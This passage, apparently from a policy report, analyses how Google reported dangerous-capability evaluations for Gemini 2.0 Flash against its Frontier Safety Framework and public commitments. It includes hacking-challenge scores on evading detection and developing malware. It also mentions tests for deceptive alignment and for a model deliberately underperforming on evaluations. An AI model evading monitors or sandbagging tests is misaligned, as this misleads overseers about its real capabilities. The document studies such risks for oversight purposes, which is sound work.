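Google had no such argument for 2.0 Flash in December 2024, because the model was the first of its generation and had no stronger counterpart on the market. The most capable model with published results was 1.5 Pro, which 2.0 Flash outperformed on most benchmarks. Evidence that a weaker model is safe doesn't establish that a stronger one is. A year later, Gemini 3 Flash likewise outperformed the older 2.5 Pro, but Google relied on results for the new Pro model.

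By February 2025, Google had a stronger model than 2.0 Flash, the experimental 2.0 Pro, which it called its best yet for coding and complex prompts. Outside groups tested a version of 2.0 Pro at some point. If the results were reassuring, Google could have used them in its own decisions about 2.0 Flash. But it published no conclusion about 2.0 Pro under the Framework, so the public could not follow the same reasoning.

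A weaker argument was available because 2.0 Flash was only slightly better than 1.5 Pro at some of the skills closest to the dangerous ones. Besides the near tie in coding, it scored 60.1% against 59.1% on a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If 1.5 Pro was far below a threshold, a slightly stronger model was probably below it too. The Framework's safety buffer depends on the same idea.

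That argument is plausible for self-proliferation, where 1.5 Pro had completed no task. But it relies on benchmarks that mostly score single answers, whereas the relevant change in 2.0 Flash was its ability to use tools over many steps. It also gives little support for conclusions about the thresholds on helping people with weapons or attacks, because there was already little evidence about 1.5 Pro in those areas. Seven months had also passed since the 1.5 results, more than twice the Framework's three-month testing interval.

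In December 2024 Google also launched a stronger variant, 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental model that reasons at length before it answers. It offered the model to Gemini app users in February 2025. Google DeepMind's list of model cards does not include one for it. Google's later experience with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think suggests that even full results for 2.0 Flash would not have established whether 2.0 Flash Thinking had dangerous capabilities.

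### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google's documentation for a major release looked very different by October 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September as "rolling out soon", then announced its release to developers, businesses and consumers in a second post on 13 October. Google DeepMind's list also dates the model card to 13 October. Dragan and Popa (2026) published Google's account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, the same day.

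For 2.0 Flash, Google covered the Framework in a single list item. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. For CBRN weapons alone, the report has separate parts on how an attacker might use the model, whether the model had reached the CCL or the lower tracked level, what outside testers found, and whether the model might have recognised the tests and done badly on purpose.

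Argon was a flagship model, so Gemini 3 Flash is a fairer comparison for the cheaper 2.0 Flash. The Gemini 3 Flash model card has only one paragraph on the Framework, but it includes a verdict, the reason for it and a link to the evidence. Google could have written something similar for 2.0 Flash in a few sentences if it had also published the supporting results.

Google still sometimes announces a model before it lists a model card. On 28 October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google was giving Carbon, its newest model, only to selected cybersecurity defenders while it worked on the safeguards. Google DeepMind's list of model cards, whose latest entry is from 5 November, has no card for Carbon. This gap matters less than the one for 2.0 Flash, because the public can't use Carbon yet, whereas any Gemini user could select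 2.0 Flash on the day Google announced it.

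## Test results for Gemini 2.0 published in other papers

Google published the 2.0 Flash model card without dangerous capability scores, but some were already public. A month earlier, eight Google DeepMind researchers had reported how an experimental version of the model performed on a new set of hacking challenges. Google released more information on the 2.0 models in May and June 2025, in documents about Gemini 2.5.

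### How Google DeepMind built the hacking test

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the usual hacking tests because they cover only some stages of an attack and because defenders can't tell from a high score which protections to strengthen. It argues that the main danger from AI is a collapse in the cost of attacks, because work that now takes experts months could become cheap enough for many more people to attempt. It compares its method to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

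The basket consists of seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops working. To choose them, the team analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They also used a public database of major incidents and the security firm Mandiant's reconstructions of real breaches. They selected attacks that are frequent, do serious damage and could become much easier with AI.

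The team then looked for bottlenecks, meaning stages of an attack that take a lot of time, effort or skill. They divided attacks into seven stages, from scouting the target to stealing data or doing damage. Mandiant's records showed how past attacks had unfolded, and experts estimated how demanding each stage was compared with the others. The bottlenecks are the right place to test a model because making an easy stage easier changes little, while removing a bottleneck could let people carry out attacks they couldn't have managed before.

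Outside developers supplied 50 challenges that test the skills needed at these bottlenecks. The challenges are private, so a model is unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. That is an advantage over InterCode-CTF, the public set on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 82%. But 18 of the challenges are variants of the other 32, so the 50 are not independent tests.

In some challenges, the model must find and exploit a flaw in a single system. In others, it must complete a task without being detected by monitoring software, or reach a goal in a simulated network of several machines. The two simplest, which the team called "strawman" challenges, only test whether the model can follow basic instructions. People with limited security experience should be able to solve the easy challenges. Medium challenges take several steps, and hard ones can be difficult for experienced practitioners.

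### What Gemini 2.0 Flash solved

The researchers used the same capture-the-flag format as Google's earlier hacking tests. They let the model run up to 30 commands on a command line per attempt. They recorded 1,270 attempts, about 25 per challenge. The challenges they listed as solved include one on which the model succeeded in only 5% of attempts.

| Difficulty | Solved by Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental |
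| --- | --- |
| Strawman | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |
| Total | 11 of 50 |

One passage in the results gives a total of 12, with six easy challenges solved and no hard ones. The figure of 11 has better support because it matches both the list of solved challenges and the success rates that Rodriguez and colleagues give for each skill: 40% for staying hidden, 30% for developing malware, 11.11% for gathering information and 6.25% for exploiting vulnerabilities. Those rates correspond to 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, or 11 of 50 in total.

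The researchers report that the model succeeded in 16% of attempts (209 of 1,270), which is hard to reconcile with the rates they list for individual challenges. Those rates would average only about 10% across all 50 challenges, even if the model never failed a strawman challenge. Perhaps the solved challenges were attempted more often than the others, or the 16% comes from a different run.

The model solved nine challenges, not counting the strawman ones. It succeeded in 40% to 66% of attempts on five of them and in 5% to 10% on the other four. Six of the nine were about avoiding detection, and those six are variations on two basic tasks. The one hard challenge it solved was a harder version of a task it had also done at the easy and medium levels, so this success is weak evidence of expert skill in general.

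Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that the model did best at staying hidden because those challenges rarely need a long series of exactly correct commands. On longer tasks, it often got small details of a command wrong. It also tended to fall back on generic strategies or keep trying slight variations of one that had failed. The team used the model's default settings, and better tools and prompts might correct some of these errors, so a determined tester could probably have got a score above 11.

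The researchers concluded that the model "still lacks the skills necessary for real-world operations". They judged that it could neither carry out a complete attack nor significantly assist with a high-impact one. This judgement closely follows the wording of the two hacking CCLs in version 2.0 of the Framework, which cover automating complete attacks and helping people with high-impact ones. The researchers didn't present it as a Framework verdict, but it amounts to a verdict on 2.0 Flash for hacking, published a month before the model card.

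The evidence is better for the first half of that conclusion, because a model that fails most of the separate steps is very unlikely to complete a whole attack. For the second half, the researchers had to infer how much the model would help a person from how well it worked alone. They also found the model "moderately effective" at helping attackers keep their access to a system without being noticed. That finding can be consistent with the conclusion, because help with one stage may not add much to a whole attack, but deciding when such help becomes significant takes judgement.

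On 2 April, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) described the work for a wider audience in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*. They wrote that present-day models, in isolation, were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. But the post gave no scores and did not name the model, so readers could not tell from it that the finding came from a test of 2.0 Flash.

### Comparing 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Pro

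Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 48 challenges from an outside supplier (8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard). These numbers match those in the March paper without the strawman challenges, so this is almost certainly the same set. Google published scores for two early versions of 2.5 Pro in its May 2025 model card and a third set of scores in the June technical report.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
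| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 Flash experimental | 4 of 8 | 4 of 28 | 1 of 12 | 9 of 48 |
| 2.5 Pro, version of 25 March | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 | 21 of 48 |
| 2.5 Pro, version of 6 May | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 | 22 of 48 |
| 2.5 Pro, as reported in June | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 | 27 of 48 |

The models in the first and last rows had different numbers of attempts and different tools, so those rows don't show that 2.5 Pro was three times as good at hacking.

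For the June results, Google gave 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, while 2.0 Flash had about 25 on average. Extra attempts raise the score even if the model is no better. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, it has a 72% chance of solving the challenge at least once in 25 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

There is a limit to how much this can explain. If a model's success rate on challenge *i* is *pᵢ*, the number of challenges it can expect to solve in *n* attempts at each is

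*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ]

Each further attempt adds less to this sum than the one before, so doubling the attempts can at most double the expected number of solved challenges. With 50 attempts at each challenge, 2.0 Flash could therefore have been expected to solve at most about 18. A more realistic limit is about 13, because the five challenges that it solved in at least 40% of attempts were nearly certain successes already, so only the other four could double. This rough estimate assumes that the researchers spread the attempts fairly evenly.

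The effect of the tools is harder to bound. For 2.5 Pro, Google used a simple program that prompted the model to think about its plans and adjust them, and the model could run Python scripts as well as commands. Being told to reconsider a plan might have helped 2.0 Flash, which tended to get stuck on one approach. In 2024, Google DeepMind's testers spent a few weeks improving elicitation and raised their models' scores by roughly 30%. A gain of that size would raise the estimate of 13 challenges to about 17, still fewer than the 21 that the first version of 2.5 Pro solved.

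2.5 Pro was therefore very probably better at these challenges, but the factor of three is not a reliable measure of the difference. It also doesn't measure progress between generations, because Google had a stronger 2.0 model than Flash, and 2.5 Pro can reason at length before it answers. Comparing 2.0 Pro with 2.5 Pro would be more appropriate. Google included 2.0 Pro in its chart but left out five of its challenges, and warned that the scores were not directly comparable.

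Later scores are also hard to interpret. Google made a few of the challenges more realistic, and therefore harder, for its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published in August. Deep Think solved 27 of 48 challenges, the same total that 2.5 Pro had reached in June, yet Google reported that Deep Think had improved on 2.5 Pro.

One of Google's unpublished alert thresholds, for helping human attackers, can't have been higher than the performance of the March version of 2.5 Pro, which solved 21 challenges and had already reached it. 2.0 Flash solved nine, only one of them hard, and was probably below the threshold.

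### Progress on the older hacking tests

Google also ran 2.5 Pro on the three sets it had used for Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to Google, scores on the easy and medium sets changed little between the 2.0 and 2.5 models because both sets had become too easy.

| Set of challenges | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InterCode-CTF (easy) | 62 of 76 | 74 of 76 |
| Google DeepMind's in-house set (medium) | 4 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
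| Set based on Hack The Box (hard) | 0 of 13 | 1 of 13 |

If there was little change from 2.0 to 2.5, most of the rise on the in-house set, from 4 challenges to 11, must have come between 1.5 Pro and the 2.0 models. The rise may partly reflect better elicitation or more attempts, and Google's remark is about "Gemini 2.0 models", so it may apply more to 2.0 Pro than to Flash. Even so, the remark weakens the argument that 2.0 Flash needed no new published results because it was only slightly stronger than 1.5 Pro. The two models scored almost the same on ordinary coding benchmarks, but those benchmarks would have been a poor guide to hacking ability if 2.0 Flash also improved at hacking.

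Even Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only one of the 13 challenges in the hard set, which supports the view that the 2.0 models were far from being able to automate attacks on realistic targets.

### Weapons, AI research and deception

Google's evidence on CBRN weapons is mostly qualitative. Experts asked the models open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, reusing prompts from tests of earlier models, and judged whether the answers were accurate, complete and usable. Google concluded from these judgements that no current Gemini model could consistently get a person through the key bottlenecks.

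In its May card, Google added that much of what the experts saw in 2.5 Pro's answers was already available from Gemini 2.0, sometimes with a single prompt. This supports Google's case that 2.5 Pro had not created a large new risk. It also means that the 2.0 models could already supply much of this technical material while the public was using them. The material may not have been enough to help anyone build a weapon, since that depends on whether it helps with the bottlenecks, but its availability was relevant to judging the December release.

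Google also used outside organisations' multiple-choice benchmarks on biology and chemistry. It ran each one 100 times, with the answer options in a different order each time, so that a bias towards one position couldn't raise a model's score. Google found that 2.5 Pro beat the best earlier Gemini model on every benchmark. These tests give a more exact comparison than the experts' judgements. Google did no open-ended assessment of chemical risks internally and left that to outside testers.

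Google tested machine learning R&D by comparing 2.5 Pro with human experts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the research problems in RE-Bench. The March version of 2.5 Pro averaged 0.73, on a scale where 0 is a poor starting solution and 1 is a good human one. Google wrote nothing about earlier Gemini models except that the gap to human experts had shrunk. This implies that 2.0 did worse, but Google didn't say by how much.

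The fourth area in Google's report is deceptive alignment, the risk that a model deliberately works against human control. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities, and did not compare it with 2.0 in the text. This result suggests that 2.0, a weaker model from the previous generation, would probably have done no better.

Outside testers worked on early versions of both Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, but the findings Google summarised in June are about 2.5 Pro. Google reported a marked increase over Gemini 1.5 Pro in the testers' hacking results and gave no comparison with the 2.0 generation.

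### A brief verdict in another model's card

On 16 April 2025, the day after the 2.0 Flash card came out, Google published a card for 2.5 Pro and promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May, Google had removed that promise from the card and added a detailed section of Framework results.

In one sentence of that section, Google wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any CCL. Google makes such a forecast when a model stays below the alert thresholds, so the sentence implies that Gemini 2.0 had stayed below both the alert thresholds and the CCLs.

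This is Google's broadest statement about Gemini 2.0 under the Framework because it covers all the risk areas. It is consistent with the low hacking score in the March paper and with the later finding that 2.5 Pro had reached no CCL. But Google gave no 2.0 scores to support it, and readers had to infer the result from a remark about a different model, published almost five months after 2.0 Flash's first release. Google also didn't specify which 2.0 model it had tested. Elsewhere in the section, it compares 2.5 Pro with 2.0 Pro. If this statement also refers to 2.0 Pro, the result would probably hold for the weaker 2.0 Flash.

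### Differences in coverage

The published evidence on the 2.0 models is much better for hacking than for anything else.

| Area | Published evidence on Gemini 2.0 | Model named | First published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | 11 of 50 challenges solved, with success rates and a conclusion | 2.0 Flash experimental | March 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | Comparisons with 2.5 Pro on two suites of challenges | 2.0 models, including 2.0 Pro | June 2025 |
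| CBRN | Experts' overall judgement, with some benchmark comparisons | "2.0" | By 9 May 2025 |
| Machine learning R&D | A remark that the gap to human experts had shrunk | None | June 2025 |
| Deceptive alignment | No direct comparison in the text | None | (none) |
| Self-proliferation and persuasion | None in these documents | None | (none) |

Of these documents, only the March paper gives a full set of scores for 2.0 Flash by name. It covers the experimental version, not the one that became generally available in February 2025. The two versions may differ little, but Google has not published a comparison of their dangerous capabilities, so it is uncertain how far the hacking results apply to the version that developers later built products with.

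Google had tested 1.5 Pro for self-proliferation and persuasion, but by February 2025 neither was a separate domain in the Framework. The lack of self-proliferation results is the more serious gap because Google had promoted Gemini 2.0 as a model for agents. Rerunning the ten tasks that 1.5 Pro had failed would have shown whether better tool use was enough to complete any of them.

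## Whether the reporting kept Google's public promises

The Framework did not require Google to publish test results, but Google had promised public reporting elsewhere. It joined voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies that October, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The three texts cover different models, so whether Google broke a promise over Gemini 2.0 Flash depends partly on which text is applied.

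### What Google signed

Seven companies made the first set of promises on 21 July 2023. The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations the company ran, limitations that affect how people should use the model, the model's effects on matters such as fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It should also include dangerous capability evaluations, as far as it is responsible to disclose them. The promise covers only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

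G7 leaders agreed their code on 30 October 2023, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process*. The third action in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls for transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". The suggested contents are close to the White House list. The code applies to the most advanced systems, but a model can qualify without outperforming every rival. This scope is wider than that of the White House commitments, but the wording is softer. The G7 called the code "voluntary guidance" and asked organisations to follow it in proportion to the risks.

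The third text is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published on 21 May 2024. (Two news articles about the later dispute, in Fortune and TIME, wrongly date the summit to February 2024.) AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists 16 organisations that had agreed to the commitments. They said they would "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also promised to assess risks before deploying a model, set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether a model had breached them.

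In paragraph VII of the Seoul text, the companies also promised "public transparency" about how they carry out their other commitments, unless it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the details they withhold with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. In paragraph VIII, they promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks. The text covers models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so it includes a model that only equals them.

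None of the three texts sets a deadline for a report, so a company could publish one months after a release without violating the wording of any of them. But a report published after millions of people have started using a model has lost much of its purpose.

### Gemini 1.5 Pro

Google has a good record on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It published dangerous capability results and a summary of outside testers' findings the week before the Seoul commitments were announced. The White House promise may not have applied, since Google had introduced the model as roughly equal to its own Gemini 1.0 Ultra and did not claim that it surpassed the industry's best models. Google's report still covered most of what the sixth commitment lists.

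The main omission was the identity of the outside testers. In its report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that monitors use of the G7 code, Google (2025) wrote that the groups testing Gemini 1.5 had included "a government body", but did not name it. This is consistent with what Zach Stein-Perlman had gathered in 2024, that the UK's AI Safety Institute was one of the testers. Google gave little detail about how governments were involved, but probably enough for paragraph VIII, which does not require names.

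### Gemini 2.0 Flash and the White House promise

Whether the White House promise applies to 2.0 Flash depends on how its scope is read. The text gives as an example models "more powerful than any currently released models", and lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the released models. If "currently" means July 2023, the promise applies, because 2.0 Flash was easily more powerful than the models available then. If it means the day a new model is released, the model would have to be more powerful than everything else available that day, and the promise may not apply to 2.0 Flash.

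On the second reading, 2.0 Flash falls just short, at least on Epoch AI's index, which gives each model a single score for general ability. 2.0 Flash scores 135 and ranked second of 94 models at its release, behind an OpenAI model from September 2024 that scores 136.

A one-point difference is weak evidence for judging whether Google kept a public promise. Epoch AI lists four benchmarks on which both models have scores, and 2.0 Flash did better on all four, for example by 64% to 58% on LiveBench. An Anthropic model from October 2024 ranks below 2.0 Flash, at 133, but beat it on four of the five benchmarks listed for both, including a software engineering test (52% to 38%). Which of the three models was the most powerful overall therefore depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI also calculated its ranking in hindsight. Google's published comparisons would not have answered the question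 either, because its April 2025 card compared 2.0 Flash only with other Gemini models.

Each reading has an awkward consequence. If the bar moves, only a company that takes the overall lead has to report, and a rival could release many models that are almost as powerful without reporting on any. If the bar stays at the level of July 2023, the promise eventually covers cheap, ordinary models, although the word "significant" would exclude some of them. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien noted in a GovAI blog post, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the White House had explicitly targeted frontier models. That supports a narrow scope, but it does not settle whether "frontier" means the frontier in 2023 or at the time of a model's release.

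If the promise covered 2.0 Flash, Google did not keep it. The card did not fix this, because Google included no results from dangerous capability tests or human red-teaming. The exception for results that would be irresponsible to disclose does little to justify the omission, because Google had published scores of the same kind for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google's researchers published hacking scores for 2.0 Flash in March 2025, which are part of what the White House text calls for, but the card does not direct readers to them.

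The White House commitments were still in effect at the time. Under their terms, the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The new administration had withdrawn an earlier executive order on AI, but the change of president did not end the commitments.

### Gemini 2.0 Flash under the G7 and Seoul texts

The scope argument is much weaker for the other two promises. Google released 2.0 Flash worldwide as the first model of a new generation and promoted it for agents, so it almost certainly counts as a "significant release" of an advanced system. It was also one point from the top of Epoch AI's index, which is close enough to "match" the leaders under the Seoul text.

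The G7 code calls for companies to report the results of red-teaming they did to decide whether a system was fit for "moving beyond the development stage". Gemini 2.0 Flash left that stage no later than 5 February 2025, and Google published no transparency report then. Google's best argument is that an experimental model is still in development, but this could apply only before that date.

Google gave the OECD a different account of its practice in a report published on 22 April 2025, a week after the 2.0 Flash model card. Asked whether its public documents include the details and results of safety evaluations and red-teaming, Google answered that they "can be found in technical reports and model cards". That was true of Gemini 1.5, whose report Google gave as its example of a technical report, but not yet of 2.0 Flash. Google also told the OECD that it evaluates its frontier models for self-proliferation,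 offensive cybersecurity and persuasion. Cybersecurity was the only one of the three with published results for any 2.0 model.

In the same report, Google called gradual release "a critical risk mitigation". It described testing a model internally, then giving it to trusted testers, then opening it to a small part of its user base. It said it had released Gemini 2.0 in phases because the ability to produce several kinds of output made the model more complex. This is a fair account of features such as image generation, which was still experimental when the card came out, but it does not describe the worldwide release of the text model.

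The Seoul text leaves more room for interpretation than some news coverage suggests. Its explicit public reporting clause covers capabilities, limitations and proper uses, and the 2.0 Flash card includes some information on all three. TIME described the text as a pledge to report system capabilities and risk assessments publicly, but risk assessments fall under paragraph VII, where the companies promised transparency about how they carry out their commitments. A company might argue that it keeps that promise by publishing a framework and stating that it ran the tests.

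This is limited transparency, however. The Seoul signatories promised to assess whether a model has breached their thresholds, and a reader told only that an assessment took place learns little about how the company carried it out. Neither exception obviously applies. Stating that 2.0 Flash had reached no Critical Capability Level would not have helped an attacker or a competitor, and Google has since published such statements about several models.

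Google could argue that its promises about thresholds were not fully due when it released the experimental version in December. The signatories had agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and Google had said it would implement its own by early 2025. The clause on reporting capabilities and limitations already applied, because the companies listed it among current best practices, but Google published no card with that information for four months.

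Google was also slow to report under paragraph VIII, which allows a company to have no outside testing but requires it to say so. Readers could not work out that Google's outside testing programme had left out 2.0 Flash until the Gemini 2.5 report came out in June 2025.

### The criticism of 2025

Most of the public criticism concerned a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released it on 25 March 2025 without a model card and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Given that claim, the White House promise clearly covered the model, even on the narrow reading.

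Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". It argued that Google had broken both the White House and the Seoul promises, and that without a card nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had done any safety evaluations. It added that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, so Google's supposedly better model might be close too.

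Two weeks later, in the Fortune article *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) added the G7 code to the promises Google had apparently broken. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told them that companies that can't keep their most basic transparency commitments are "clearly releasing models too quickly".

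Google published a six-page card for 2.5 Pro on 16 April, which Bankston called "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he saw two possible explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its tests, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all users. He also worried about Google's plan to publish a fuller report only once per model family, because a version tuned for cybersecurity, for example, can behave quite differently from the model it came from.

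In *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Gülen (2025) wrote that experts found the document lacked key safety details and made the model's risks hard to assess. One of them was Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Thomas Woodside was also reacting to 2.5 Pro when he remarked on the long gap in Google's dangerous capability results, but his remark applies to 2.0 Flash as well, because Google had released that model during the gap.

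In late August 2025, a group of UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. The signatories, 60 at first and later 63, came from the UK Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) demands that Google treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and state for each release which governments and other outsiders tested the model, and when.

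The letter relies mainly on paragraph VIII. PauseAI's background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, argued that Google had broken the promise to assess risks before deployment only "in spirit", but had explicitly broken paragraph VIII by not answering reporters who asked whether governments had tested the model. This distinction is sensible because the promise on risk assessment is about doing the work, and calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate", while paragraph VIII is about explaining, which Google had declined to do.

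Google then answered in part, telling TIME that it had shared 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and with outside groups including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The UK institute had received the model only after its release. By then Google had published detailed dangerous capability results for 2.5 Pro, so the lawmakers' remaining complaints were about lateness and the details of outside testing.

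None of these articles, nor the letter, mentions 2.0 Flash, although Google's reporting on that model was slower and less complete.

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First public release | 11 December 2024 | 25 March 2025 |
| Model card | 15 April 2025, after 125 days | 16 April 2025, after 22 days |
| Framework results in the card | None | 28 April 2025, after 34 days |

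Critics had good reasons to focus on 2.5 Pro, which was the stronger model and the one Google presented as leading the field. But they did not make the same argument about 2.0 Flash, and the argument that Google broke its White House promise is weaker for that model.

### Google's defence

A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". In August, Google told Nolan that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones (*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025). Google made its more specific arguments about 2.5 Pro, but they also apply to 2.0 Flash.

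The most important reason given for releasing 2.5 Pro without a model card is that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave this reason to the news site TechCrunch on 3 April 2025. According to TIME, she said that Google had already run safety tests on 2.5 Pro. An experimental release was meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before its production launch, when Google would publish a card.

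If a model is going to change, a company may reasonably want to document the version that people will build products on. But the White House promise concerns "public releases", and none of the three texts exempts experimental models. These releases also don't seem "limited". Google had given 2.5 Pro to all its free users days before Doshi spoke, and it had offered 2.0 Flash just as widely in December.

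The experimental label can explain why 2.0 Flash had no card from December to early February, but not the rest of the delay. On 5 February, Google said in its release post that developers could "now build production applications with 2.0 Flash". By Doshi's rule, the card was due then, but it came 69 days later. When she explained the rule, 2.0 Flash had been generally available for 57 days and still had no card.

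Google also pointed out that it had tested 2.5 Pro internally before release. Its spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that this included development and assurance evaluations, but did not mention tests under the Framework. The card for 2.0 Flash lists all three kinds. Testing before release counts towards the promises to assess risk but not the promises to report. It also makes the delay harder to excuse, because Google already had results it could have published.

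The third argument is that Google publishes its fuller reports once per model family. One long report on several related models is efficient to write and may be easier to use than a dozen short ones. However, the White House and G7 texts refer to "all new significant" releases, so a family report satisfies them only if each important model has adequate reporting of its own in the meantime. Gemini 2.0 Flash lacked this, and Google was free to decide what counted as a family and when the family was complete.

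A fourth defence, which Google did not use in its replies to Fortune and TIME, is that a model is not at the frontier. OpenAI used this defence in April 2025, when it declined to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because its own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, the earlier model for which OpenAI had published results, so nobody outside the company knew whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold. 2.0 Flash compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro in much the same way as GPT-4.1 did with GPT-4o.

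Other companies were also late or brief. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool for long research tasks, 22 days after release, the same delay as for the 2.5 Pro card. xAI had published nothing on Grok 4 more than a month after releasing it. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had targeted Google partly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The group's reasons for choosing Google don't affect whether Google kept its own promises.

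### Reporting duties in law

No regulator could enforce the three promises. Bankston told Fortune that lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements that companies can't shirk, and some legislatures have since done so.

When Transformer criticised the release of 2.5 Pro, a California bill called SB 53 had just passed out of committee. It became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The act requires large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The voluntary commitments set no such deadline. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. The act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Google has never published how many operations it used to train 2.0 Flash, so outsiders can't tell whether a model like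 it would be covered.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Most of the documentation goes to regulators and to businesses that build on the models, so the public may see little of it.

The dispute over experimental releases could arise again under the California act, because its definition of deployment excludes giving a model to others mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company could try to claim that exception for a public experiment, though it would be hard to argue that a worldwide release in a consumer app is mainly a test.
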